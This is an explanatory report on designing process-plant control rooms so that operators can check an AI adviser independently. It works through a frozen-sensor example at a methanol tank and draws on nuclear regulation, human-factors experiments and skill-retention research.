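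Now suppose the pressure transmitter has stuck at 101,900 pascals when the nitrogen fails. The AI uses that transmitter, and its panel displays "pressure normal". The operator can compare the reading with two others, the nitrogen flow N and the flow of liquid from the pump L. At a constant temperature the pressure should change at a rate of about

(P / V) × (N − L).

With no nitrogen entering and 4 cubic metres of liquid leaving an hour, the pressure should fall by about 136 pascals a minute, so after ten minutes the display should show a drop of more than 1,300 pascals. If the reading has not changed, something is wrong, whatever the panel shows.

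A stuck transmitter can even cause the upset. If its reading sticks slightly above the set value, the controller closes the nitrogen valve a little to bring the pressure down. The reading does not change, so the controller keeps closing the valve until no nitrogen enters. The screen still shows a pressure that is slightly too high, and an AI that relied on this reading might recommend reducing the nitrogen flow.

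The comparison shows that the readings conflict but not why. The pressure may be normal and the nitrogen meter broken. Or all three readings may be right because the relief valve has opened and air is replacing the missing nitrogen, which is the most dangerous case. Operators should not assume that a faulty instrument caused the mismatch. A pressure gauge on the tank would reveal a stuck transmitter, and an oxygen reading would show whether air had entered.

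The comparison depends on what each instrument actually shows. Many gas meters convert the flow to standard conditions, such as 0°C and normal atmospheric pressure. On such a meter, the 4 cubic metres that the tank needs would appear as about 3.7, so operators would always see a shortage that did not exist. The liquid reading should also come from a flow meter, because a "pump running" lamp may show only that the control system has told the pump to run. The valve light at Three Mile Island had the same flaw.

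### Ways to fill a gap

When tracing reveals a question that operators could not answer without the AI, the company can provide the missing evidence in several ways. Costs vary too much between sites for a price list to be useful, so the table lists the main expenses instead.

| Option | What it can detect | Main costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate transmitter | A wrong reading from the AI's sensor or an error in the AI's calculation | The instrument, a new connection to the vessel, calibration | A blockage, design defect or calibration mistake can affect both transmitters |
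| Hard-wired alarm | A reading beyond one limit, even with the computers down | A switch, cable, panel space and regular tests | Silently; it also shows no trend |
| Safety-system reading | A stuck or drifting ordinary sensor | A one-way data link and a display | Covers only quantities the safety system measures; may share a network or screen |
| Material-balance display | Leaks, stuck gauges and unnoticed filling | Engineering time, perhaps more flow meters | One bad input spoils the result; small meter errors add up |
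| Field round | Local gauge readings, valve positions and visible leaks | Staff time and exposure to hazards | Too slow for fast upsets; people may write down what they expect |
| Senses or portable instruments | Gas, heat, noise and vibration | Training, calibration and staff time | Little evidence about conditions inside a vessel; can put people in danger |

For the methanol tank, the safety instrumented system's pressure reading is probably the best one to display, because the sensor already exists and belongs to equipment that the AI cannot alter. The company has to display the reading through a one-way connection out of the safety system. The basic control system could then raise an alarm when this reading and the ordinary one differ by more than a set amount. If the AI makes that comparison instead, operators lose the warning when the AI fails.

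A separate transmitter gives the same kind of evidence where the safety system has no sensor. Fitting a second transmitter of the existing model to the same pipe connection saves money but loses much of the benefit, because one blockage could freeze both readings. The NRC guidance lists identical designs and identical copies of software among the conditions that make digital systems vulnerable to a shared failure. An instrument that works on a different principle and has its own connection is a stronger check.

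Hard-wired alarms bypass the computers, but the accidents at Texas City and Buncefield showed that a switch can fail without any sign. The company has to test the whole chain from switch to alarm, and tell operators at what reading the alarm should sound so that they can notice if it stays silent.

Whether field operators can help depends on how quickly a problem develops. If a field operator reads the tank gauge every two hours and the nitrogen fails at a random moment, the chance of a reading within the next 40 minutes is one in three, and within the first 5 minutes about 4 per cent. Rounds suit slow problems, such as a gradual leak or a level estimate that has drifted for days. In a fast upset, control-room operators have to call somebody to the tank, so they need an indication that prompts the call.

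The nine agencies advise using vibration and temperature sensors and people's own senses, which suits equipment such as pumps better than the inside of a tank. People also tend to sense a problem late. At Buncefield, drivers noticed the vapour cloud after the petrol had spilled. Nobody should walk towards a suspected gas release to find out whether the AI is right, so where that is the only check, a fixed gas detector is a better investment.

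### Displays that make the relations visible

The operators at Milford Haven and Texas City had to compare flows on different screens and do the subtraction themselves. A material-balance display does it for them:

what has entered − what has left − the change in what the vessel holds = the imbalance.

With perfect instruments and no leak, the imbalance is zero. Suppose the methanol tank receives no delivery in an eight-hour shift and the pump's meter shows that 32 cubic metres were removed. If the level gauge shows a fall of only 24 cubic metres, then 8 are unaccounted for. The gauge may have stuck, the meter may be wrong, or methanol may be coming in by an unknown route. If the gauge shows a fall of 40, a leak is a likely explanation.

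A flow meter that reads 1 per cent too high on 4 cubic metres an hour creates an imbalance of 40 litres an hour in the calculation. This error could hide a steady leak of the same size, and waiting longer would not help, because both grow at the same rate. The display should therefore show the expected error along with the imbalance. It must also use a measured level, because a level calculated from the flows would always make the imbalance zero.

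Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, applies this idea to the whole process. Designers work out the physical relations that govern the plant, such as the balance of mass and energy, and draw them so that a broken relation is visible at a glance. For the methanol tank, two bars could show the nitrogen flowing in and the liquid flowing out, with a line joining their tops that tilts when the flows differ. The pressure trend beside it should fall or rise with the tilt. A tilted line next to a flat pressure trend would mean that the transmitter is stuck or that air is coming in.

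Most of the early experiments used students and a small simulated process. Burns, Skraaning and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control*, tested licensed operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. They compared ecological displays with traditional ones and with a more advanced conventional design, in scenarios with and without applicable procedures. The ecological displays improved situation awareness where no procedure applied, mainly while operators were still detecting the problem. In the other conditions they brought no consistent improvement, and operators did worse with them on some individual measures.

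That result is useful here because an AI trained on past operation is also likely to be weak in upsets that the procedures don't cover. Jamieson (2007) tested professional operators on a simulated petrochemical process. Operators whose ecological display also included task information finished the scenarios faster and with fewer control actions than those with conventional screens. Faster completion does not prove greater awareness, but the result suggests that the benefits extend beyond students and nuclear plants.

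*Minimal Instrumentation May Compromise Failure Diagnosis With an Ecological Interface* (Reising and Sanderson, 2004) identifies a weakness in displays of relations, which need enough sensors to establish those relations. If designers replace missing measurements with calculated values, a relation may hold on the screen even when it has failed in the plant. For the same reason, the graphics should run in the basic control system and show the raw readings beside the combined picture. None of these experiments gave operators a wrong AI diagnosis, so they don't show whether a better picture of the process would lead people to reject one.

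### A precedent from nuclear power

American nuclear regulators have dealt with a similar problem since 1993. Digital safety systems usually contain several copies of the same equipment, so that one can fail without disabling the rest. But a hidden design defect can be present in every copy and disable them all at once. According to the NRC guidance, engineers cannot fully test digital systems or know all the ways they might fail, except in a few relatively simple designs. The same limits apply at least as strongly to a large AI model.

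The Commission's 1993 policy, as the NRC quotes it, required "a set of displays and controls located in the main control room" that let operators start the most important safety functions by hand and monitor the supporting readings. The Commission revised the policy in May 2023. The fourth point of the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* now requires these displays and controls to be "independent and diverse" from the new digital instrumentation and control (I&C) system, so that a shared failure is unlikely to disable both.

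The requirement applies only to readings for critical safety functions, meaning those that prevent a direct and immediate threat to the public. Examples for existing reactors are controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant in the reactor, and isolating the containment building and keeping it intact. At Three Mile Island, operators had no direct reading of how much coolant was in the reactor.

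To satisfy the reviewers, the plant's owner must list the smallest set of displays and controls operators would need to do the job, show that people can carry out the manual actions reliably, and provide procedures and training. The NRC says a manual control should connect to the safety equipment at a point beyond anything the shared failure could disable, so that its command doesn't have to pass through the failed computer.

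The current wording does not require the separate displays to be hard-wired or built to the standard for safety equipment, as long as they are good enough for the conditions and unlikely to fail with the main system. An owner may also propose another approach if the plant design is equally safe. The guidance explaining these points tells NRC staff how to review applications. Owners do not have to comply with it, but they must identify and justify any differences.

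The NRC is also considering changes to how owners introduce digital equipment. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), an AI-assisted news report from November, describes a draft that would remove wording that owners had read as a ban on replacing certain digital protection systems without prior approval. The draft concerns the approval route, and the report mentions no change to the requirement for separate displays. But under the draft, NRC staff might examine fewer of these upgrades before they go ahead, which would leave more of the tracing to the owners.

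These rules do not cover refineries or chemical works, and they concern digital safety systems, with no mention of AI advice. A failed safety system may do nothing when it should act, but a failed AI adviser can produce a convincing explanation, so separate displays may not be enough to change an operator's mind. A process company could still borrow the idea of a minimum set. For the methanol tank, it might consist of the safety system's pressure reading, the nitrogen and liquid flows, an oxygen reading, and switches for the pump and backup nitrogen that work without the AI. A small set is easier to maintain and practise with than a duplicate control room. Every extra instrument adds cost and complexity, and an unmaintained one can mislead operators, as the gauges at Texas City did.

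### Operating a plant from a distance

If the control room is on shore and the installation has no crew, operators lose the easiest independent check, which is having someone walk to the tank and read the gauge. A technician who needs two hours to get there by boat will arrive too late for an upset that takes 40 minutes. In his 2024 talk, Markussen asked whether remote operators can "independently verify the AI's situational awareness". He proposed that the system monitor itself and warn operators when it degrades, and that critical systems might also need independent monitoring.

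Research offers only general guidance on design. For *Human Factors and Design Principles for Safe Remote Operations*, Saghafian, Sætren and colleagues (2025) searched in November 2022 for principles that had worked in the petroleum industry and found nine suitable papers. These recommend involving operators early, showing trends in both normal and abnormal conditions, and giving alarms enough context for operators to diagnose the problem. They also recommend analysing in advance how each part could fail and introducing faults in a simulator. But the researchers acknowledge that little empirical evidence supports specific design measures.

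Several of the papers recommend an open architecture, in which equipment from different companies connects to a single operator interface. This can spare operators from moving between incompatible screens, and on drilling rigs it can reduce duplicate equipment in hazardous areas. But it also puts data processing and display in one place, so if the AI runs there too, a single fault could affect everything the operators see. A company can use a common interface for normal work and still keep a small second display that receives data from the plant independently.

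Sensor signals may have to cross the sea or a long stretch of land to reach the control room. If they all travel over one link, even ten separate sensors give little protection, because the link may freeze and leave the last normal values on the screen. A simple way to detect this is a counter that the controller at the plant increases every second. If the number on the operator's display stops changing, the readings beside it are old. A second link that uses different equipment, such as a satellite connection alongside a cable, can keep the minimum set of indications available when the first fails.

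A fixed camera can partly replace the field operator. If it points at a mechanical pressure gauge, the control-room operator can read a value that has not passed through the plant's transmitters. The picture must reach the control room without going through the AI, because software that reads the dial and displays only a number would make the operator depend on software again. The camera also needs its own time display and enough light, and someone has to clean the lens and check the gauge on maintenance visits.

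Where remote operators cannot get independent evidence in time to stop an upset, automatic protection at the plant has to stop it rather than the operators, using its own sensors and without needing the link to shore. The company should also decide beforehand how long the plant may keep running after the independent readings are lost, so that operators don't have to decide this with only the AI's account of the plant.

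## Designing AI advice so that operators still check the plant

A second pressure reading doesn't help if the operator accepts the AI's recommendation without looking at the reading. Whether operators check it depends partly on how the company designs the advice, including when the advice appears and how much work it takes to accept.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, sorts attempts to prevent over-reliance on AI into two groups. Some designs push people to weigh the evidence themselves, and others explain the AI or show how certain it is. Plants need the first kind more, because operators' independent awareness has to come from evidence outside the AI. There is little control-room research on this question. In *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, Cho and Lee (2026) note that how to present AI diagnoses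 to operators has received little discussion. Many of the relevant experiments come from medicine and military simulations, so their exact percentages may not apply to a refinery.

### One tank and two screens

Suppose the methanol tank's ordinary pressure transmitter freezes at 102,300 pascals during a small, harmless rise. Because this is above the set value of 101,900, the controller gradually closes the nitrogen valve, and at 2:00 p.m. the valve is fully shut. The pump is still removing 4 cubic metres of methanol an hour, and the gas space is 50 cubic metres. The safety instrumented system has its own sensor, which works correctly:

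| Time | Reading the AI uses (pascals) | Actual pressure and safety-system reading (pascals) | Difference (pascals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | 102,300 | 101,900 | 400 |
| 2:02 p.m. | 102,300 | 101,630 | 670 |
| 2:05 p.m. | 102,300 | 101,230 | 1,070 |
| 2:07 p.m. | 102,300 | 100,960 | 1,340 |

At 2:02 the AI makes a recommendation. On the first version of the screen, the panel shows "Tank pressure high. Keep nitrogen shut off", with an "Accept" button underneath. The operator glances at the ordinary pressure reading, sees that it is high, and accepts. Accepting switches the nitrogen controller to manual with the valve shut.

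If the safety system acts at 100,900 pascals, it stops the pump between 2:07 and 2:08, and the reactor begins to run short of methanol. The operator finds out only then that something is wrong, and the panel still shows a high pressure. If the safety system also fails, the pressure is low enough by about 2:40 that it is certain to damage the tank.

The second version gives the same recommendation and adds two lines: "Assumes the ordinary pressure transmitter is working" and "Compare with safety-system pressure. Do not follow if they differ by more than 500 pascals." The operator sees readings of 102,300 and 101,630 pascals, which differ by 670, and does not accept the recommendation. The comparison doesn't show which sensor is wrong, so the operator halves the pump rate, which does little harm either way, and asks a field operator to read the gauge on the tank. Slowing the pump delays the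 shutdown from about 2:07 to about 2:13. The gauge reading matches the safety system's, so the operator opens the nitrogen valve by hand.

Whether a check reveals a fault depends on which readings the operator compares. If the panel had prompted the operator to compare the pressure with the position of the nitrogen valve, the two would have agreed, because the controller had closed the valve in response to the frozen reading. Where there is no second pressure sensor, nitrogen flow is a better choice than valve position, because zero flow is inconsistent with a steady pressure.

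A single comparison at 2:00 would not have revealed a problem, because the difference was only 400 pascals. The screen should therefore show both trends side by side and keep them there after the operator accepts the recommendation. Engineers should write these checks in advance for each kind of recommendation, because an AI that has misread the situation may suggest a check that appears to confirm its mistake.

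When the control system already has both of the numbers to be compared, an automatic alarm on the difference is more dependable than a check by the operator. The operator's check is more useful when a person has to supply part of the evidence, such as the reading on a mechanical gauge or whether a tanker delivered methanol that morning.

### Why an explanation is not independent evidence

Adding an explanation to the first screen would not have exposed the fault. The AI might have explained, "Pressure is 400 pascals above its set value, and more nitrogen would raise it further." That reasoning is sound, but it relies on the frozen reading. An explanation describes how the AI got from its inputs to its advice, but doesn't add a new measurement of the tank.

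An explanation can still reveal bad reasoning. If the panel attributed a rise in pressure to cold weather, an operator would know that cooling a gas lowers its pressure and could reject the advice. But an explanation may also misdescribe what the AI did. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) documents cases in which a language model explaining another AI system's behaviour wrote well-formed but wrong accounts. The paper assumes that such accounts would mislead operators, but acknowledges that this was not tested on people. Markussen and colleagues are similarly concerned that the realistic wording of plans written by language models may lead people to agree instead of thinking critically.

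### What explanations did in experiments

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested whether people use advice better when they can see the reasoning behind it. Each of 131 students completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. In half of the missions, graphs showed how the adviser had scored each vehicle.

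Comparing the graphs with the map could also reveal the adviser's errors. If the adviser had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph.

| | Basic information | Reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

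Seeing the reasoning made the students faster and more willing to accept good advice, but it did not reliably help them reject bad advice. These figures imply that they chose correctly in about 83 per cent of missions with basic information and 87 per cent with the reasoning, compared with 83 per cent in practice missions without an adviser. Practice came first, so the comparison is rough, but an adviser that was wrong a quarter of the time seems to have added little unless it showed its reasoning. The students also had an advantage over the operator at the tank because their map was always right.

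Explanations have had similar effects in other fields. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* examined questions about radiology reports, focusing on those that people tended to get wrong without AI. When the AI's answer was correct, people were right 88.9 per cent of the time with an explanation and 76.4 per cent without one. Explanations are much less useful when the AI is wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

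*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared several ways of presenting AI suggestions about tutoring. Wrong suggestions led people to wrong decisions whether the AI gave only a label or added written reasoning or highlighted passages. When the AI gave only a label and it was wrong, tutors made the wrong decision in 66 per cent of cases and people recruited online did so in about 76 per cent, so expertise helped only a little.

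People can make the same error as an AI without having followed its advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases. Doctors who never saw the AI's suggestion gave that diagnosis in 19 of 47 cases, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. A company that counts how often its operators agree with bad advice therefore also needs to know how often they would have made the same mistake without it.

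### Showing what the automation is doing

Markussen and colleagues distinguish explanations, which give the reasons behind an AI's output, from transparency, which shows what the system is doing now and what it plans to do next. A transparent display for the tank might show that the controller closed the nitrogen valve at 2:00 p.m. because the pressure reading was high. An operator who saw this would at least know that no nitrogen was coming in.

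The best control-room evidence on transparency comes from three experiments with licensed nuclear crews in full-scale simulators, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019). In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed what individual controllers, interlocks and automatic programs were doing. In the third, the automation took over the steps of the operating procedures, and showing its activity did not improve performance. An AI that chooses and carries out whole sequences of actions is closer to the third case.

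Transparency does not reliably improve awareness either. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviewed 17 studies. Nine measured situation awareness, and some of these found an improvement while others found no effect. In one study that found an improvement, nuclear operators rated their own awareness, but the formaldehyde experiment suggests that people can know less without feeling less informed. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, found similarly weak evidence for a leading military model of transparency.

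However, hiding automation can be dangerous. Skraaning and colleagues describe how the developers of the Boeing 737 MAX deliberately made an automatic flight-control function invisible to pilots, and they treat the aircraft's crashes as a failure of transparency. Showing operators which valves the automation has moved, and when, is easy and has some support from the nuclear experiments, more than displaying the AI's full reasoning does.

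### How much time the operator has

In his 2024 talk, Markussen described explanations as essential for building trust but "not very useful in time-critical systems". DNV's report similarly recommends that when operators must act quickly, the screen show a few essential readings and a concise description of the suggested action. It can show more when they have time to think.

The students' results partly contradict this view. The students had only 25 seconds, and a well-drawn picture of the adviser's reasoning made them faster. But it did not help them catch wrong advice, which is what matters most when operators are supposed to check the AI independently.

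Johnsen and Park (2025) write in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* that people in a crisis can take 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly. In the tank example, the safety system stops the pump after about seven minutes. The operator can compare two numbers in that time, but reading a paragraph about the AI's reasoning would take time the operator needs to check the plant.

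Explanations are more useful when a problem develops slowly. If the estimated level in the tank has drifted for three days, an engineer can ask which readings the AI relied on and compare them with the delivery records. Explanations are also useful in training, where operators can study why the AI did well in one upset and badly in another. Markussen recommends transparency for training and for approving the system before use. But an AI that learns or receives frequent updates may stop behaving as it did when the operators trained with it, so they would need to repeat some of that training after a significant change.

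### Asking for a judgement before showing the advice

The screen can also hold back the AI's advice until the operator has recorded a judgement. The operator has to check the plant to make that judgement, and any disagreement with the AI then becomes obvious. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that make people think before accepting advice. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes, in which AI explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

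People may also hold on to a wrong first judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looking for abnormal tissue in the oesophagus made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. Correct AI advice turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one in about 8 per cent of decisions, but in 16 per cent the doctors disregarded correct advice and ended up with the wrong diagnosis. Deciding first therefore doesn't guarantee a good final decision, though these figures don't show what the same doctors would have done if they had seen the advice first.

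The AI may detect a problem that the operator has not noticed. Revealing its advice in stages gives the operator the warning immediately, but lets them make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The panel first displays "Check methanol tank pressure", without a diagnosis. The operator chooses a likely cause from a short list, such as nitrogen supply, pressure controller, faulty instrument or don't know, and then sees the AI's recommendation. If the operator hasn't answered within a minute, the recommendation appears anyway. "Don't know" has to be an acceptable answer, or people will guess. For upsets that leave only a minute or two to act, the recommendation should appear at once.

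### Uncertainty and missing data

A percentage beside a recommendation looks like the chance that it is right, but the AI may have calculated it on the assumption that its readings are correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recommendation to keep the nitrogen off is right 95 per cent of the time when the transmitter works and 10 per cent of the time when it is frozen. If the transmitter is frozen in one in ten of the cases where the AI makes this recommendation, the overall chance of its being right is

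0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865,

or 86.5 per cent. It would be more honest to display "95 per cent, if the pressure transmitter is correct", which also reminds the operator what to check.

Even an accurate confidence figure may not improve decisions. In the vehicle experiment, about half of the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent, and the labels were accurate. Overall, they did no better than the students who didn't see the labels. The labels changed how readily they agreed with the adviser, but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. When the adviser was highly confident, they accepted 91 per cent of its correct recommendations and rejected 64 per cent of its wrong ones. When it was somewhat confident, they accepted 87 per cent of the correct ones and rejected 74 per cent of the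 wrong ones.

Tatasciore and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which pilots saw an icing aid's confidence change from case to case. This made them less prone to automation bias, but they commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, including correct advice. A low confidence figure would be more useful if the screen also showed the operator which reading could confirm or refute the advice.

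Missing data need a separate warning, so the panel could show whether each input is measured, estimated or missing. It should also flag any reading that has stopped fluctuating, because a frozen transmitter can send the same number every second, which makes the age of its last signal look normal.

### Alternatives and unexplained alarms

GridOptions, a tool for electricity grid operators, presents evidence for and against a range of options instead of singling out one recommendation. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) describe it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. They think this format uses operators' expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance on the AI, but they give no figures.

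The same format would suit a nitrogen fault for which the AI gives a 60 per cent chance of a failed supply and a 40 per cent chance of a failed controller. The screen could list both causes and identify the nitrogen valve's position as the reading that distinguishes them, leaving the operator to make the diagnosis. Diagnosing the fault takes longer than following an instruction, and the correct cause may not be on the list. In the frozen-transmitter example, the format would help only if the list included a faulty instrument.

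The original alarm list should also stay in view beside the advice. The AI could mark which active alarms its diagnosis accounts for, so that the rest stand out. In the tank example, a low-pressure alarm from the safety system's sensor would be hard to reconcile with "Tank pressure high". During a flood of alarms like the one at Milford Haven, operators would also need a fixed display of the most important alarms, and the AI should not be able to change that display.

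### One click or a check

An "Accept" button is fast, but it lets operators agree without looking at the plant. Adding a box marked "I have checked the pressure" does little to prevent this. The experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues showed that even opening the right readings does not prove that an operator has checked them.

The screen could instead ask a question that requires an operator to interpret the plant's readings, such as whether the safety system's pressure is rising or falling. Or it could have no "Accept" button, so operators must carry out the action on the ordinary controls, where the relevant readings are in front of them. Operators at ENEOS Materials did something similar at first, typing in the AI's settings themselves. Neither method is foolproof, because operators can still copy a number or answer a familiar question without thinking.

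Checks also take time. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants with AI advice first acted on the nitrogen failure an average of more than three minutes sooner than those without it, so a 30-second check would still leave most of that advantage. Ten checks would take five minutes of a 12-hour shift, but a hundred would take 50 minutes. Many of those would come during upsets, when operators are busiest.

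If the AI is right 98 per cent of the time, 49 of every 50 checks will find nothing wrong, and operators will be tempted to click through them. Companies should therefore require checks only where a mistake would be hard to reverse or would weaken a safeguard. Operators should have to check advice to shut off the tank's nitrogen, for example, but a single click is enough to accept a rise in its flow from 3.9 to 4 cubic metres an hour.

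A company should not rely on operators' checks to make an AI system safe if its advice is often wrong. The Norwegian energy company Equinor planned to use an AI assistant in a control room and tested it with operators in a simulator. *AI on human terms*, an article in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's journal, reports that the assistant's decisions were not reliable enough and that Equinor ended the project.

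## Practising without the AI and taking over from it

When an AI assistant is reliable enough to keep, operators get little practice at running the plant without it. If it fails, they may have the right readings in front of them but no longer remember how to respond.

### How operating skill fades

Bainbridge expected operators' skills to fade if they only supervised. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, 2022) reviews 58 studies of this skill decay, which it defines as the inability to recall knowledge and skills after a period without using them.

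An operator who has followed AI recommendations for two years may still know how to run the plant without them. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention*, start from a theory that learned skills stay in memory but become harder to recall as more recent and more frequently used knowledge competes with them. For this operator, the competing knowledge is how to follow recommendations. If the theory is right, a short refresher can restore much of the older skill.

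According to Klostermann and colleagues, people retain simple procedures with few steps more easily than complex mental work such as monitoring a process, noticing changes and predicting what will follow. Those three activities roughly describe situation awareness. At the methanol tank, an operator might remember for years which switch starts the backup nitrogen, but lose the habit of comparing the nitrogen flow with the pump flow to see whether the backup is needed.

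The review describes two accidents during rare tasks at chemical plants. In one, workers preparing two vessels for infrequent maintenance closed and isolated only one valve. Nobody recognised the signs of a leak on the control system, and the escaped liquid caught fire and burned an operator. In the other, staff prepared a plant for Hurricane Harvey, but none of the experienced operators could remember how bad earlier floods had been. They could not keep a flammable material cold enough, and it decomposed and burned. Both plants depended on knowledge that people seldom used, though neither case proves that forgetting was the main cause.

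### What a refresher can restore

Frank and Kluge measured how much skill people lose in two weeks. In three experiments in 2014 and 2015, they taught 240 engineering students, 80 per experiment, to start up a simulated plant that separates waste water into purified water and gas. The training took two hours. A week later, three-quarters of the students had a refresher of about 30 minutes, and in the third week everyone had to start the plant without help.

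The refresher took one of three forms. Some students practised the startup four times with the manual at hand. Others attempted it once, as a test. The rest did exercises on a computer, such as putting the steps in order, without running the plant.

The startup also differed between experiments. In the first, students carried out 13 steps in a fixed order. In the second, they then had to choose further steps according to which of two temperatures had passed its limit. In the third, they had to run a second, shorter sequence at the same time. The average output, in litres of purified gas, was:

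| Startup task | No refresher, week 1 | No refresher, week 3 | Computer exercises, week 3 | Single test, week 3 | Practice, week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 337 | 83 | 113 | 135 | 207 |
| Steps depend on temperature | 396 | 19 | 1 | 160 | 106 |
| Two sequences at once | 490 | 44 | 157 | 159 | 294 |

The drop between the first and third weeks overstates how much the students forgot, because the first-week figure is each student's best of four attempts and the third-week figure is a single first attempt. But operators also get only one attempt in a real takeover.

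The comparison between groups in the third week is fairer. Across the three experiments, students who had a refresher made fewer mistakes than those who had none, and practice reduced mistakes more than the single test did. When the steps depended on temperature, the computer exercises were almost useless. The test group produced more than the practice group in that experiment, but the difference could be due to chance.

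An upset at the methanol tank is most like the second experiment, because the remedy depends on whether the nitrogen supply or the controller has failed. Talking operators through the procedure in a classroom probably won't help much if that is all the company does.

The students also had to check the level in one tank every 50 seconds. In the first experiment, those without a refresher made an average of 1.9 of the three checks at the end of training but 0.3 in the third week. Among those who practised, the average fell from 1.8 to 1.2. Perhaps students struggling to remember the next step had no attention left for the tank. An operator whose skills have faded may likewise stop looking at the plant when it matters most.

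Frank and Kluge conclude that the single test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time. But they also report that the test and the practice each took about 30 minutes, and that students could practise in groups of four but took the test one at a time. Practice therefore seems the better choice for most refreshers, with an occasional unaided test to check whether it has worked.

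These experiments tested only novices, over intervals of weeks, as Frank and Kluge acknowledge. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) had already criticised retention studies for using intervals too short for some kinds of work. Experienced operators probably forget more slowly, but they may go years without using a skill.

Research in the chemical industry is recent and limited. *What should I do now* reports two field studies. In one, 24 trainee chemical technicians practised emergencies in virtual reality, and made fewer errors and responded faster. In the other, 45 people took part in three short workplace sessions on teamwork, and used those skills more afterwards. Aviation and shipping have well-established refresher training, but according to the paper, the chemical industry has no comparable standard. Each company therefore has to design its own programme.

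### Planning the practice

Ordinary work will not provide enough practice. Suppose a plant has five crews and ten upsets a year, of 12 equally common kinds. Each crew then meets about two upsets a year, and any particular kind once in six years on average. If an AI system is helping, the crew may not have to diagnose the upset even then.

Operators can practise handling dangerous faults only in a simulator, which should include the AI panel so that they can see the AI fail. Live shifts without the AI help operators regain the routine of watching and adjusting the plant, and show whether the crew has enough people to work without it. The company should hold these shifts only in steady operation with every safeguard in service, and should decide beforehand when to end each one.

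A 12-hour manual shift on the ENEOS butadiene tower would involve about 48 adjustments. If five crews each worked one such shift a month, the AI would be off for 720 hours a year, about 8 per cent of the time. The plant would lose roughly 8 per cent of the AI's steam savings. A company can weigh that loss against the consequences of having nobody who can run the tower by hand.

Practice should first cover the upsets that operators must recognise without the AI. Each upset should then appear with different AI failures, because the students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment learned mainly to catch the kind of failure they had already seen. In one session the AI might give no warning of a nitrogen failure, and in another it might name the wrong cause, rely on a frozen sensor or stop working. The AI should be right in most runs, or operators will learn to reject everything it reports.

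Operators need to understand the automation as well as the process. JPT's *Drilling automation* makes the same point about drilling crews. Operators of the methanol tank should know which sensors the AI uses and what it will do if one freezes.

No experiment supports a particular practice interval for experienced operators. A company could begin with half an hour of individual practice a month and a two-hour crew exercise every quarter. For 20 operators, that comes to 280 hours a year, less than 1 per cent of their working time, plus the instructors' time and control-room cover while operators practise. Instructors should record each operator's first attempt at each task in a session, before any warm-up. The company can lengthen the interval for a task if first attempts stay good, and should shorten it if they get worse.

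Plants have to schedule practice for individuals as well as crews. Klostermann and colleagues quote a chemical plant operator who said that, despite good intentions, knowledge gets lost when somebody is away from the work for a long time. Anyone returning from a long absence should have a refresher before taking charge of the controls.

Small refreshers can work, according to the review. Ruhr University Bochum (2022) reports that feedback during initial training helps people retain complex skills. Software that guides learners' eyes to the relevant readings helps too. Operators should also practise without such guidance, since they will not have it if the system fails.

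Taking over from the AI may require more than one operator. Suppose the AI sets five valves, each of which would need a three-minute manual adjustment every 15 minutes. One operator adjusting them all would have no time to watch the rest of the plant. With three valves, the operator would have six minutes in every 15 to do so. The company must therefore provide a second person, return some valves to conventional automatic control or reduce production during a takeover. It should test that arrangement with the smallest crew it allows at night.

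### A time budget for the methanol tank

A crew can have the right skills and still take over too late. The following time budget is illustrative, and the times for the crew's actions are assumptions.

The nitrogen supply fails when the tank has 50 cubic metres of gas space, and the low-pressure alarm sounds at 101,200 pascals, the bottom of the safe range. If the safety instrumented system works as in the earlier example, it stops the pump about two minutes later and protects the tank. If the system fails and the pressure keeps falling at the rate worked out earlier, the pressure will be low enough to be certain to damage the tank about 34 minutes after the alarm.

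| Step | Minutes needed | Minutes since the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the alarm is a real problem | 8 | 8 |
| Diagnose the failed supply | 10 | 18 |
| Open the backup supply in the field and wait for it to start | 12 | 30 |

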